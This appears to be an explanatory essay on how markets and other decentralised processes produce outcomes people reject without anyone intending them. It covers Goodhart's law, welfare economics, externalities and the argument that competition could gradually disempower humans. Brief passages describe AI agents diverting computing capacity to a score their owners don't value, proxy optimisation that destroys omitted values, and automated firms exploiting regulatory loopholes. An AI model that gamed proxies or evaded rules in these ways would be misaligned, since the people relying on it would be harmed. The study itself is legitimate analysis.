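# Misalignment Without an Agent in Markets and Other Decentralised Processes

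## How a process with no purpose can work against people

Misalignment without an agent occurs when a process regularly produces outcomes that people would reject, even though no person or machine in it is aiming for them. In a traffic jam, for example, every driver wants to get home, but together they block the road. Possible larger examples are an overfished sea, a news feed that fills with outrage because outrage gets clicks, and an economy in which companies hand decisions to AI systems mainly because their competitors have done so. Economists have long studied such results as market failures. Some AI researchers now argue that the same mechanism could gradually strip people of influence over their own society, even if every AI system obeyed its owner. Others think the real danger lies elsewhere, or that competition will mostly keep AI systems useful.

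The word "misalignment" comes from AI safety, where it normally describes a machine whose goals differ from those of the people who built or use it. A market has no goals, so anyone who calls a market misaligned must first explain how something without goals can move in a direction.

### Direction without a plan

*The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting states towards a small set of end states, and continues to do so after disturbances. A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls to the bottom, and does so again if someone pushes it back up the slope. Moving billiard balls do not qualify, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. An optimising system does not need a mind. A tree is one, though nobody could say which part of it does the optimising and which part undergoes it.

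A population of people or firms can develop a direction of this kind through adjustment, where each member sees what the others do and picks the best reply until nobody gains by changing. It can also develop one through selection, where members with some trait survive, grow or attract imitators more often than the rest, so the trait spreads even if no member changes.

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) worked out how far selection alone could explain what firms do. Textbooks assumed that firms maximise profit. Alchian objected that this gives a manager no guidance under uncertainty, because every action has a range of possible results and nobody knows which will occur. Economists can observe which firms made money and stayed in business, and those firms survive whether they made it by calculation, habit or luck. In Alchian's illustration, thousands of travellers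 leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only cars still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might praise their drivers for foresight they didn't have. If the petrol stations were on another road, different drivers would get through, even though no driver had changed course.

The same reasoning applies to wages. Suppose wages rise and every businessman says he has left his workforce unchanged. Firms that happen to use less labour per unit of capital now have lower costs, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up using less labour although no firm changed how much it used. Blume and Easley (2007) quote Alchian at the head of *Market Competition and Selection*, their dictionary entry on the subject, beside the remark that most economic models still assume extreme rationality.

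Real managers do have purposes, and Alchian put them back into the model as imitation and trial and error. Firms copy whatever the successful ones seem to have in common, and some copy badly and stumble on something better. The survivors need not be good, even at making profits, because they only have to beat the competitors they actually face. Alchian compares trial and error to a nearsighted grasshopper on a heap of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but may have no way to reach the top of the heap. Selection also depends only on what shows up in profit, so a firm can harm other people and still survive if the harm doesn't reduce its profit.

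### Two firms and the replacement test

A numerical example shows how adjustment works. Two firms, A and B, are developing rival products, and each manager chooses careful or fast development. If both are careful, each earns 3. If both are fast, each earns 2, because both rush out a worse product and neither gains an advantage. If only one is fast, it earns 4 and the careful firm earns 1. The table lists firm A's earnings first.

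| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, the manager of A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by taking care. If B is fast, the manager of A gets 2 by going fast and 1 by taking care. Going fast is therefore better by one point whatever B does. The manager of B faces the same numbers, so both go fast and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had taken care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

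If A replaced its manager, the payoffs would stay the same, so a new manager who cares about earnings would also pick fast. One with a conscience could choose to take care instead, but only if doing so were worth more than one point to them personally. The firm would then earn 1 while its rival earned 4, which few boards would accept for long.

With many firms, selection produces the same result even if no manager changes their mind. Suppose a share *p* of firms are fast, the rest are careful, and firms meet in random pairs. A fast firm earns 4(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 4 − 2*p* on average, and a careful one earns 3(1 − *p*) + *p* = 3 − 2*p*. Fast firms earn one point more at every value of *p*, so if firms grow in proportion to their earnings, *p* keeps rising. Average earnings over all firms are 3 − *p*, so they fall as *p* rises. If one firm in a hundred is fast at the start, fast firms are the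 majority after fifteen rounds.

The outcome depends on the payoffs. A fine of two points for fast development would make careful development the better choice for each firm, whatever the other did, and a binding agreement between them would also work. The table leaves out costs to customers and bystanders, which economists call externalities.

To test roughly where a harm comes from, one can replace one participant and check whether the result changes. The reasoning comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), which objected that analysts sorted AI risks only into misuse and accidents. Both labels point to one agent, such as a criminal or a careless engineer, whose better behaviour would have made the harm much less likely. In many situations, they argued, the risk would stay about the same if any one agent behaved differently. Similarly, after an avalanche it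 can be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than who set it off.

If a fraudster is emptying people's accounts, and the thefts stop once someone honest has the job, the harm came from intent. If a company's AI system pursues something its owner never asked for, and the harm ends when the owner replaces it with one that does what they want, the harm came from a single misaligned system. If the replacement changes nothing, as with the two firms, the harm came from structure. The AI researcher Andrew Critch uses the term "agent-agnostic" for a process that keeps its direction through such replacements.

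The test works better where people have little room to choose. The philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn argued in 1994 that theories of rational choice are most credible under those conditions. As Protevi (2016) summarises their case in *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*, a firm's position is enough to predict what it will do under hard competition, whatever the people who run it are thinking. Haslanger (2012), in *Social Explanation and Social Structure*, draws a similar distinction between an office and the person who holds it. The person matters more when there is more room to choose. A new chief executive at a company with no serious rivals could change a great deal, even if the old one meant no harm.

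Real cases also tend to mix structural pressure with individual error. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car was involved in a fatal crash. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake for fear that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. The engineers also felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Other engineers under that pressure might well have done the same. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* nonetheless counts the crash partly as an accident, because the engineers showed some incompetence, and treats structure as a way of looking at any harm rather than as a separate class of harms. This view seems right, and it makes the replacement test a question of how much of the harm would remain if the people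 involved were replaced.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The firms in the table compete for earnings, and earnings are a proxy, a measurable quantity that people pursue in place of what they care about. Proxies are hard to avoid. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) points out that a competition has to rank competitors on some scale, and that the qualities people want to rank them by, such as patients' health or the truth of a research finding, are not available as numbers when the decision is made. Hospitals therefore compete on patient numbers, and scientists on publications.

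Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart originally observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four ways this can happen, taken from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. First, the measure may be only loosely related to the goal, so a coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets players whose skill is less exceptional than their height. Second, the relationship between the measure and the goal can disappear when the measure is pushed to an extreme. Third, the measure may be only a symptom, so changing it doesn't affect the underlying condition, as when someone warms a thermometer to heat a room. Fourth, people who know what the measure is can game it.

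How much damage optimising a measure does depends on the measure's errors. Suppose *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *M* is the measure, *G* the goal and *ξ* the error. If *G* and *ξ* are independent, normally distributed and equally spread, a candidate who scores 4 above average on *M* is on average 2 above on *G*, so pushing up the measure still helps, at half the rate. Pushing it up can do harm when the error has a heavier tail, meaning that very large errors are more common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, a higher *M* goes with a lower *G* among the top scores. When the goal has the heavier tail, the measure stays useful under strong pressure, a case that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls benign. A complaint that some industry "optimises a proxy" is therefore incomplete without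 an account of how the proxy fails and how hard the industry pushes on it.

Under competition, a proxy can shape people's practices without anyone pursuing it. Braganza treats the proxy as the counterpart of fitness in biology, the quantity that determines which practices get passed on, and cites a model of science by Smaldino and McElreath. In that model, laboratories that compromise on rigour publish more, and their methods spread. Rigour declines even though no scientist changes methods in response to incentives.

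### Aligned with whom?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) uses "alignment" to mean the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively, and applies the word to both AI systems and the large systems of a society. The coffee trade is fairly well aligned by this definition, because customers can reliably buy coffee even though farmers, shippers and baristas work mostly for their own reasons. The definition concerns only the fit between what a system produces and what people want, so the system need not have a purpose. The paper sets aside whether the system is also just.

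The remaining question is whose wants count. The two-firm table doesn't require weighing one firm's wants against the other's, because both prefer 3 to 2. Most disputes are harder. For example, a delivery service can please its customers while exhausting its drivers. What people buy is some evidence of what they want, though sometimes weak evidence. The essay *A market is a neural network* notes that markets have supplied opium and tobacco as well as food and clothing, because people would pay for all of them. A stricter test is whether the people who live with an outcome would reject it if they understood how it came about and what else was possible. If only some of them would, it is better to say who loses than to speak of harm to "people".

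### Are corporations already superintelligences?

A popular comparison conflates all of this with the fear of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The best-known version is Chiang's (2017) *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. Elon Musk had described an AI that is given the job of picking strawberries and ends up covering the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang, a science fiction writer, argued that technologists find this believable because they work in companies that already behave this way. The imagined AI lacks insight in that it never considers whether what it is doing is a good idea. The people in charge of a corporation can presumably consider this, but capitalism does not reward them for it. Chiang concluded that the fear of AI is sincere but reflects the technologists' own habits, and that people should worry instead about the power of Google,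 Facebook and Amazon.

The essay's best point is the one about insight, and the two-firm table supports it. Each manager can see that both firms would do better if both took care, but knowing this doesn't help them.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, replied to Chiang in 2018 in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He agreed that the feared AI shares a mechanism with processes that already exist. Evolution, markets and electoral politics are all "non-human optimizers", and Facebook consists of people who know that users value friendships offline, yet the company has no incentive to act on what they know. But Alexander rejected the conclusion that this likeness makes fears about AI absurd. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, and nobody infers from this that there will never be fusion power. The claim that Silicon Valley is projecting also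 misidentifies where the theory came from, since the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it before Silicon Valley took it up. Some of Alexander's commenters thought he had missed the point because Chiang was really writing about capitalism. But Chiang does say that the fears need not reflect a real threat, and the likeness doesn't support that claim.

Economists objected to the essay for different reasons. Digitopoly's *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017) called its claims about corporate power overblown, because antitrust scrutiny does restrain the big companies. It also argued that Facebook sells no version without advertisements because users would not pay more for one than the advertisements bring in, so the advertisements probably do not annoy them much. This is a reasonable account of what users will pay, but it leaves out the effects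 on anyone else.

The comparison can also cut against the people who fear AI. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, took the standard argument for an AI catastrophe and put "corporation" wherever it had "AI". Corporations pursue goals, their goals do not match human ones, and they gather power, yet few people expect them to end the world. Anyone who makes the argument about AI therefore owes an account of what is different. (One reply, *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, objects that governments are the stronger organisations and so the fairer comparison.)

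Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* supplies such an account. Its yardstick is a paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips.

| | Corporation | Paperclip maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | No faster than its staff | Can act before people react |
| Growth | Hires people, who must then explain things to each other | Runs perfectly cooperative copies, or one bigger mind |
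| Self-improvement | Cannot redesign its employees' minds | Can rework its own algorithms |
| Strategy | Often worse than its smartest employee's | May use tactics no human has imagined |
| Restraint | Staff, directors and owners who might balk | None |
| Rivals | Equals, governments, trading partners, the public | Possibly none, if it gets far enough ahead |

Having many employees helps a corporation with work that can be divided. Boeing, for example, designs a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. Size helps much less with strategy, as when Garry Kasparov won a chess game against "the World". Managers also risk personal prosecution and disgrace, whatever the company stands to gain. Arbital warns against arguing that superintelligences are no more dangerous than corporations. It warns equally against calling corporations "the real danger" without first showing that superintelligence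 is harmless or improbable.

The comparison with a paperclip maximiser shows that pursuing a narrow measure can hurt people without anyone being malicious or stupid, and that an organisation may never act on what people inside it know. It is almost useless for predicting how a superintelligence would behave. It also fits markets worse than corporations. A firm can have a strategy, such as Volkswagen's use of software to cheat emissions tests, but a market has no strategy of its own. Shutting down the paperclip maximiser would end the danger, but if one of many fast firms is shut down, the others take its customers.

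Several of the restraints in Arbital's list exist only because corporations consist of humans. Staff work at human speed, refuse some orders and fear prison. A company that gave most of its work to AI systems would lose much of that restraint, even if none of the systems were superintelligent and all of them did as they were told. Kulveit and colleagues likewise argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests fairly steadily only because they needed humans in order to function.

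## What a market maximises, and how economists explain its failures

Welfare economists begin with a case in which people who pursue their own interests produce a good result for everyone, and then ask what is different when the result is bad. They judge the result by Pareto efficiency, which means that no change could make one person better off without making another worse off. When such a change is possible, economists call the situation a market failure. The two firms that rushed their products were in this position, because both would have preferred a payoff of 3 to the 2 they got.

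The first welfare theorem is that a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient under certain conditions. In this equilibrium, people buy what they like best within their budgets, firms make as much profit as they can, and supply equals demand. In *The Invisible Hand and Modern Welfare Economics*, Stiglitz (1991) treats the theorem as the precise form of Adam Smith's idea that an invisible hand leads self-interested people to serve the public. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu worked out the modern version in the 1950s.

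To prove this, suppose a different allocation would make Anna better off and nobody worse off. Anna's new goods must cost more than her income at current prices, or she would have bought them. Everyone else's new goods must cost at least as much as their incomes, or they could have bought them and had money left for something extra. In total, the new goods therefore cost more than the whole economy's income. But that income includes the largest profits firms can make at those prices, so firms could not produce the difference.

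Nobody in this argument needs to care about anyone else. It does rely on conditions that real markets meet only in part.

| Condition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| No buyer or seller can move prices alone | A monopolist makes less so that it can charge more |
| Every effect on other people has a price | A factory pollutes a river for free |
| People can trade everything they care about, including risks | Workers cannot insure against their trade disappearing |
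| Buyers and sellers know what they are trading | Owners of good used cars refuse to sell |
| Sellers cannot change what people want | A firm profits by creating a craving |

The theorem also treats technology as given, although much of modern competition is about changing it. Stiglitz notes that firms racing for a patent can spend too much or too little on research, depending on the details of the race.

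### A sum weighted by income

An economy has many Pareto efficient outcomes. One person could own everything while the rest starve, and that would still be efficient if feeding them meant taking something from the owner. Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, showed what singles out the one that a market reaches. A competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utility,

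*W* = *α*₁*U*₁ + *α*₂*U*₂ + … + *α*ₙ*U*ₙ,

where *U* is a person's utility, or well-being, and the weight *α* is one divided by that person's marginal utility of income. Marginal utility of income is how much one more pound would add to someone's well-being. It is usually smaller for the rich, so the rich get larger weights.

The weights are simple if utility is logarithmic, which means that doubling someone's income always adds the same amount to their well-being. An extra pound is then worth 1/*M* to a person with income *M*, and that person's weight is *M*. Suppose Anna has an income of £90, Ben has £10, and both spend everything on bread at £1 a loaf. Anna gets 90 loaves and Ben gets 10. A planner with 100 loaves would divide them the same way to maximise 90 log *a* + 10 log *b*, where *a* and *b* are the numbers of loaves Anna and Ben receive. A planner who weighted both people equally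 would give them 50 each.

Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, call this "one dollar one vote". They derive it by assuming that everyone is equally keen on at least one good, but that assumption isn't necessary. A worked model from the software company GAMS (2009) shows that income is still the weight when tastes differ, as long as each person spends fixed shares of income on each good.

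The weighted sum is a mathematical device that Negishi introduced to prove that an equilibrium exists, not the market's goal. The equilibrium determines the weights, so they change whenever incomes do. Negishi also assumed that firms do not become more productive by growing, which is a better fit for wheat farms than for software. Still, the result shows fairly exactly whose wants a well-functioning market serves.

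The answer matters if people come to share an economy with buyers who want different things. Suppose people receive all of an economy's income, which is 100, and spend 20% of it on food. Then companies appear that are run by AI systems and put everything they earn into more computers, and people's share of income falls to 10%. People still spend 20% of what they have on food, but this is now 2% of all spending, so the food budget has dropped from 20 to 2. To bring it back to 20, the economy must grow tenfold, which takes about 78 years at 3% a year. Even then people eat as well as before only if food costs no more, and companies that want land for data centres may have bid up the price of farmland. (How far people's share would really fall depends largely on who owns the machines.)

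Every condition of the first welfare theorem can hold throughout this story. Economists would then find no market failure, assuming the other buyers count, because feeding people better would mean taking something from those buyers. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, points out that the theorem needs a list of those whose welfare matters, which economists could leave unstated while the only buyers were humans. If the new buyers are machines that have no welfare and no human owners, moving resources from them to people harms nobody, so the outcome would be inefficient by Perrier's definitions.

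Climate economists have to choose between these ways of counting. RICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy, uses Negishi weights. Its makers wanted to keep the model from recommending huge transfers from rich countries to poor ones, which they thought politically unrealistic. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* (2016) objected that a government that cannot redistribute income can still count each person's gains and losses equally when it chooses other policies.

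Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, gave everyone equal weight in RICE while still ruling out transfers. The best single carbon price for the world was about 15% higher than under the Negishi weights. When Lang let the price differ between regions, total emissions were 21% lower than under the Negishi weights. Most of the rise in the single price came from Africa, which faces the largest marginal damages and has the fastest population growth, but whose people had received little weight because their incomes are low.

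### Harm without a price

Pollution is the standard example of an externality. Suppose a factory sells its product at 10 a unit, which is also what each unit is worth to buyers. Its marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, is *q* when it makes *q* units. Each unit also causes harm worth 4 to people downstream. The factory expands until its marginal cost reaches the price, so it makes 10 units. If it had to count the harm as a cost, it would stop when *q* + 4 = 10, at 6 units.

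| | 10 units | 6 units |
|---|---|---|
| Value to buyers | 100 | 60 |
| Cost of production | 50 | 18 |
| Harm downstream | 40 | 24 |
| Net benefit | 10 | 18 |

The market outcome wastes 8. As with the two firms, a kinder manager would probably not change this for long. A tax of 4 a unit removes the whole loss, because the factory then keeps 6 from each sale and maximises its profit by stopping at 6 units. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed such taxes in the early twentieth century. The two-point fine in the two-firm game was also a Pigouvian tax, because going fast reduced the rival's score by exactly two points.

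The tax leaves 24 of harm in place, because preventing it would cost more than the harm itself. The government does not have to get the tax exactly right. A tax of 2, half the correct amount, lowers output to 8 units and cuts the loss by three quarters, from 8 to 2.

Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the parties might solve the problem themselves. If the factory has the right to pollute, cutting output from 10 units to 6 costs it 8 in profit and spares the people downstream 16 in harm. Both sides are better off if the people downstream pay the factory between 8 and 16 to make the cut. If the people downstream have a right to clean water, the factory can buy their permission to make 6 units, which earn it 42 in profit and do 24 in harm. Output is 6 in both cases, although different people pay.

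This works only if the law settles who holds the right, both sides know how large the harm is, they can enforce the deal, and bargaining costs less than the 8 there is to gain. One landowner downstream could probably manage it, but a thousand households would struggle because each would prefer to let the others pay. People not yet born cannot bargain at all. If the people downstream are poor, output may also depend on who holds the right, because they may be unable to offer much for clean water that they would refuse to sell cheaply if the right were theirs. Coase thought that bargaining was often too expensive, which is why the law's choice of who holds the right matters so much in practice.

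### Hidden information and exploited weaknesses

Some failures arise between buyers and sellers who would both gain from a deal. George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars gave the classic case. Suppose the values of cars to their owners are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one. At a price of 60, only owners whose cars are worth 60 or less to them will sell, so the average car on offer is worth 30 to its owner and 45 to a buyer, and nobody will pay 60 for it. The same thing happens at every other price, because the average car on offer is worth at most three quarters of the price to a buyer. Trade stops, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

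Nobody in that market takes advantage of anyone. In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue that free markets also routinely produce deception and manipulation. They compare sellers to shoppers at a supermarket checkout. Each shopper looks for the shortest queue, so a short queue doesn't stay short. Sellers look for profit in the same way, so if people have a weakness that someone can make money from, a seller will soon exploit it. The bakery chain Cinnabon puts its shops in airports and shopping centres, where the smell of cinnamon rolls reaches people who hadn't planned to eat one. If Cinnabon had never opened, another company would probably have done much the same.

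Gym contracts show how such a practice can survive competition. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier studied three American health clubs and found in 2006 that members on a flat fee of over $70 a month came 4.3 times a month on average. They paid more than $17 a visit when they could have bought a pass at $10 a visit. A club that pointed this out would lose about $27 a month on each member who switched to passes. Rivals can compete by lowering the flat fee, which gives members some of the money back, but none of them earns anything by correcting the mistake.

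The checkout argument applies to protection too. If people will pay to avoid being fooled, someone can profit from selling them reviews, tests and guarantees. Akerlof and Shiller argue mostly from cases. These cases make it hard to believe that competition alone keeps sellers honest, but they don't show how much of ordinary trade harms buyers. Measuring this also requires a standard for what people really want other than their purchases, because economists usually treat a purchase as evidence that the buyer wanted the thing.

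### Why inefficiency is the normal case

Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, showed that market failures like externalities and the used-car problem are the rule, and efficient markets are the exception. Ordinarily, when someone's purchases raise a price, the effects on other people cancel out, because sellers gain what buyers lose. But people also care about things that have no price of their own, such as the average ability of job applicants or how careful other insured people are. If a change in prices alters one of these, the effects no longer cancel.

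Greenwald and Stiglitz test for this by imagining a small tax *t*, with payments that leave every household exactly as well off as before. The money the government has left over, *R*, changes by

d*R*/d*t* = Σ (∂*π*/∂*z*)(d*z*/d*t*) − Σ (∂*E*/∂*z*)(d*z*/d*t*).

Here *z* is the thing without a price, *π* is a firm's profit, and *E* is what a household must spend to stay as well off as it is. The first sum runs over firms and the second over households. Unless the two sums cancel, or *z* doesn't respond to taxes or subsidies, some small tax or subsidy yields money that could make everybody better off.

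Suppose, for example, that a fire extinguisher costs a household 10 a year and reduces its expected fire losses by 15. If insurance covers 80% of losses, the household itself saves only 3 and doesn't buy one. The other 12 would go towards lower premiums for everyone, so if every household bought an extinguisher, each would be better off by 5. A subsidy of 8 cuts the price to 2, which is less than the 3 each household saves, so they all buy. Each household pays 8 in tax to fund the subsidy and is still better off by 5. If insurers could check every home cheaply, they would offer a discount for extinguishers and no subsidy would be needed. Greenwald and Stiglitz recommend subsidising goods that prevent insured losses and taxing those, such as alcohol, that cause them.

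In this example the government knows no more about any household than the insurers do, which is the point of the theorem. Economists say that such a market is not even "constrained" Pareto efficient. A market without full insurance can still be efficient if there is only one good, everyone is alike, or nobody minds risk, but few real economies meet any of these conditions.

Stiglitz answers two objections. The first is that markets might be only slightly inefficient, since information might be only slightly imperfect. He replies that in some models a tiny cost of searching for a better offer is enough to give sellers monopoly prices, and that nobody has shown that real information is nearly perfect. This is fair, but it leaves the size of the loss unknown. The second objection is that private firms could do whatever the government does. He replies that an insurer could try to discourage smoking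 by making customers buy cigarettes from it at a high price, but they would buy them elsewhere, whereas a government can tax every packet. This seems right about what governments can do, but it doesn't show that they would do it well, and Greenwald and Stiglitz explicitly leave out the politics of choosing a tax.

### Optimising a measure that leaves something out

AI researchers have reached a related result. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine that pursues a proxy for what people value. People care about *L* attributes of the world, but the proxy includes fewer than *L* of them. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources, so at some point more of one means less of another.

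Their illustration is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and overall value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Suppose the first two start at 3 each and the last two at 6 each, for a total of 18. The designers tell the system to maximise revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. At first this helps, and if all four reach 5, the total is 20, the highest possible. But the system keeps going, and if diversity and well-being cannot go below zero, it ends with about 7.1 on each of the two measured attributes and zero on the others. The sum of the measured attributes, which is the proxy for overall value, has risen from 6 to 14.1, while the total has fallen to 14.1, below the initial 18.

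The theorem also covers cases in which an omitted attribute can fall much further. For any level of well-being, however low, maximising the proxy will eventually leave people below it if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every proxy that omits something, provided that pushing the world far enough in any direction ends in a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns satisfy this condition if each further gain in an attribute matters less and less compared with the resources it uses up. The theorem also assumes that the proxy stays fixed and that the machine pushes it as high as possible.

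Relaxing those assumptions changes the result. If the machine leaves the omitted attributes as they were, every gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. People can also keep replacing the proxy with whatever they currently care about most, which works if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for them to keep up. The first remedy resembles a fixed limit on pollution, and the second a tax that a government revises as it learns about new harms. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), a later paper, proves that any error in a proxy condition, however small, leaves room for a catastrophic proxy, but adds that many proxies are not catastrophic and that the one in its proof is not a natural choice.

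A competitive market differs from a single machine with a single proxy because workers, landowners and suppliers all charge for what a firm uses. Much of what people value therefore appears in somebody's accounts. The factory ignored the river completely, but it still stopped at 10 units because its own costs were rising. The theorem applies better to things that nobody can charge for, and these become more of a problem as production gets cheaper. If the factory's marginal cost fell to half of *q*, it would make 20 units when 12 would be efficient, and the loss would double to 16, even though each unit would do no more harm than before.

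*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) combines the two lines of work. In its model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it to raising a score that the owners don't value. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, a loss that hits every firm becomes more likely. An investor deciding how much AI capacity to install takes that risk as given, much as the factory ignores its effect on the river.

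### What the framework takes as given

Pareto efficiency doesn't determine who should have what. Argenziano and Gilboa observe that trade doesn't create the inequality in their model, because people trade from whatever they owned at the start. Economists usually answer objections to the resulting distribution with the second welfare theorem. Under stronger assumptions than the first welfare theorem needs, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth at the start and leaving the rest to the market. As Stiglitz describes this view, too much wealth in too few hands justifies taxes but isn't an argument against capitalism.

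The transfers are hard to design because they must not depend on anything people can change. People can work less to avoid an income tax, for example, and a government rarely knows enough about each person to set a tax that they can't influence. Redistribution therefore usually reduces efficiency. The theorem also assumes a government that is willing and able to redistribute, which people might no longer have if they lost influence over their society.

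The framework also doesn't explain where wants come from. Stiglitz criticises economists for treating it as dogma not to ask how tastes are formed, and says some even explained mass unemployment as a sudden increase in people's taste for leisure. Argenziano and Gilboa give an example in which two people, one of them a wine expert, must share a fine bottle and an ordinary one. The expert would enjoy the difference more, so total enjoyment is higher if the expert gets the fine bottle. But the expert learned to taste the difference by drinking good wine, and the other person could learn too. If consumption changes people's tastes, their present tastes are not enough to decide who should get what.

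A company can make its customers want something and then sell it to them, and a measure based on purchases will record a gain. Perrier argues that satisfying a want someone else has induced is not worth the same as satisfying one that a person formed freely, and expects the difference to matter more as AI systems shape people's choices. Perrier restates the first welfare theorem for an economy where wants can be induced, and the original proof still works if prices or rules cover every channel of manipulation, or if those channels stay fixed. Someone would still have to find the channels and decide which kinds of influence count as manipulation, and market prices are little use for either task.

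## The view that society can fail though every AI system obeys its owner

Several AI researchers argue that people might lose control of their society even if engineers solved intent alignment, so that every AI system tried to do what its owner wanted. They expect competition to give companies, governments and individuals good reasons to hand one task after another to AI systems, until very little depends on people. Companies and governments would then have less reason to serve people.

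The argument developed over about ten years, mostly in essays and blog posts. The early ones were about competition in general, and later ones looked more closely at what people do that makes a society serve them.

### Giving things up to keep pace

Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch* named the general mechanism after a god in the Hebrew Bible to whom people sacrifice children. The poet Allen Ginsberg had already used the name for the cruelty of modern civilisation. Alexander used it for competition in which someone gains an edge by giving up something they value, rivals have to do the same, and everyone loses it without keeping any advantage. In one of his examples, rats live comfortably on an island and some of them spend time on art. Once the island is full, rats that only look for food leave slightly more offspring. After some generations no rat makes art, even though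 none of them ever turned against it.

Alexander also asked why human life isn't like this already, and found four restraints. When resources are plentiful, people can do unprofitable things and survive. Bodies have limits, so an employer who works people to exhaustion gets less out of them. Firms have to attract customers and workers, and politicians have to attract voters. People can also agree on rules and enforce them. He expected technology to weaken all four. For instance, the owner of a coffee plantation has to offer wages that pickers will accept. If someone invents a robot that picks coffee better and more cheaply, the owner no longer has any business reason to care how the pickers live.

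He hoped for a single superintelligence that shared human values and was far enough ahead to stop everyone else from competing. Later versions of the argument are mostly about a world with no such system, where many AI systems serve many competing owners.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replied that Alexander was too pessimistic, because he seemed to assume that people are entirely selfish, and that making them 95% selfish would be enough to change the outcome. Suppose this means that people give a stranger's loss 5% of the weight they give their own. They would then refuse any gain that caused others a loss more than twenty times as large, which would rule out some very harmful choices. It wouldn't have stopped the two firms from rushing their products, because each manager gained one point by going fast and the rival lost only two.

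Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) applies the idea to companies. It begins with a firm that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. The final customer is a mother who buys a car to drive her child to football. The firm then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, each time for a sound business reason. An automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries now go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated firms. If every company did the same, the economy could keep growing without benefiting anyone.

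Alexander had trouble explaining how the last human customer would disappear. He imagined a steel company and a maker of mining robots that sell only to each other and could go on expanding without people. But the first firms have to sell to people, and the next ones to firms that sell to people, so nobody has a reason to set up such a closed loop, though one could arise by accident. He also thought people would remain the final shareholders.

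A long chain of firms could still drift away from what people want. If each of a hundred firms meets 99% of the needs passed to it, and the errors compound, the chain meets only about 37% of the original needs. The loss would be smaller if the errors partly cancelled out.

Alexander worried more about regulation. A law against something profitable gives a company a reason to look for loopholes, and an automated company might be much better at finding them and have no employees who would object to using them. Governing companies would then become the same problem as aligning AI. He didn't expect this future, because he thought a superintelligence would probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it.

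### Technology that works as intended

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued for looking at structure without relying on any story about the distant future. Besides offering the replacement test, they argued that a technology can make a situation more dangerous while working exactly as its makers intended. Their example is Europe's railways before 1914. Armies mobilised by interlocking timetables, which left governments few options between doing nothing and calling up everyone at once, so a government that feared an attack had reason to mobilise early. Historians still dispute how much this contributed to the First World War.

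AI could have a similar effect if it gets good at finding hidden missiles and submarines. A country that might lose its nuclear weapons to a surprise attack is under pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if its leaders want only to defend themselves. Competition also affects whether countries adopt autonomous weapons. Robert Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, thought his country would adopt them only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by fighting at machine speed. If both sides reason like this, a false report that one of them has done so could be enough to make both adopt the weapons.

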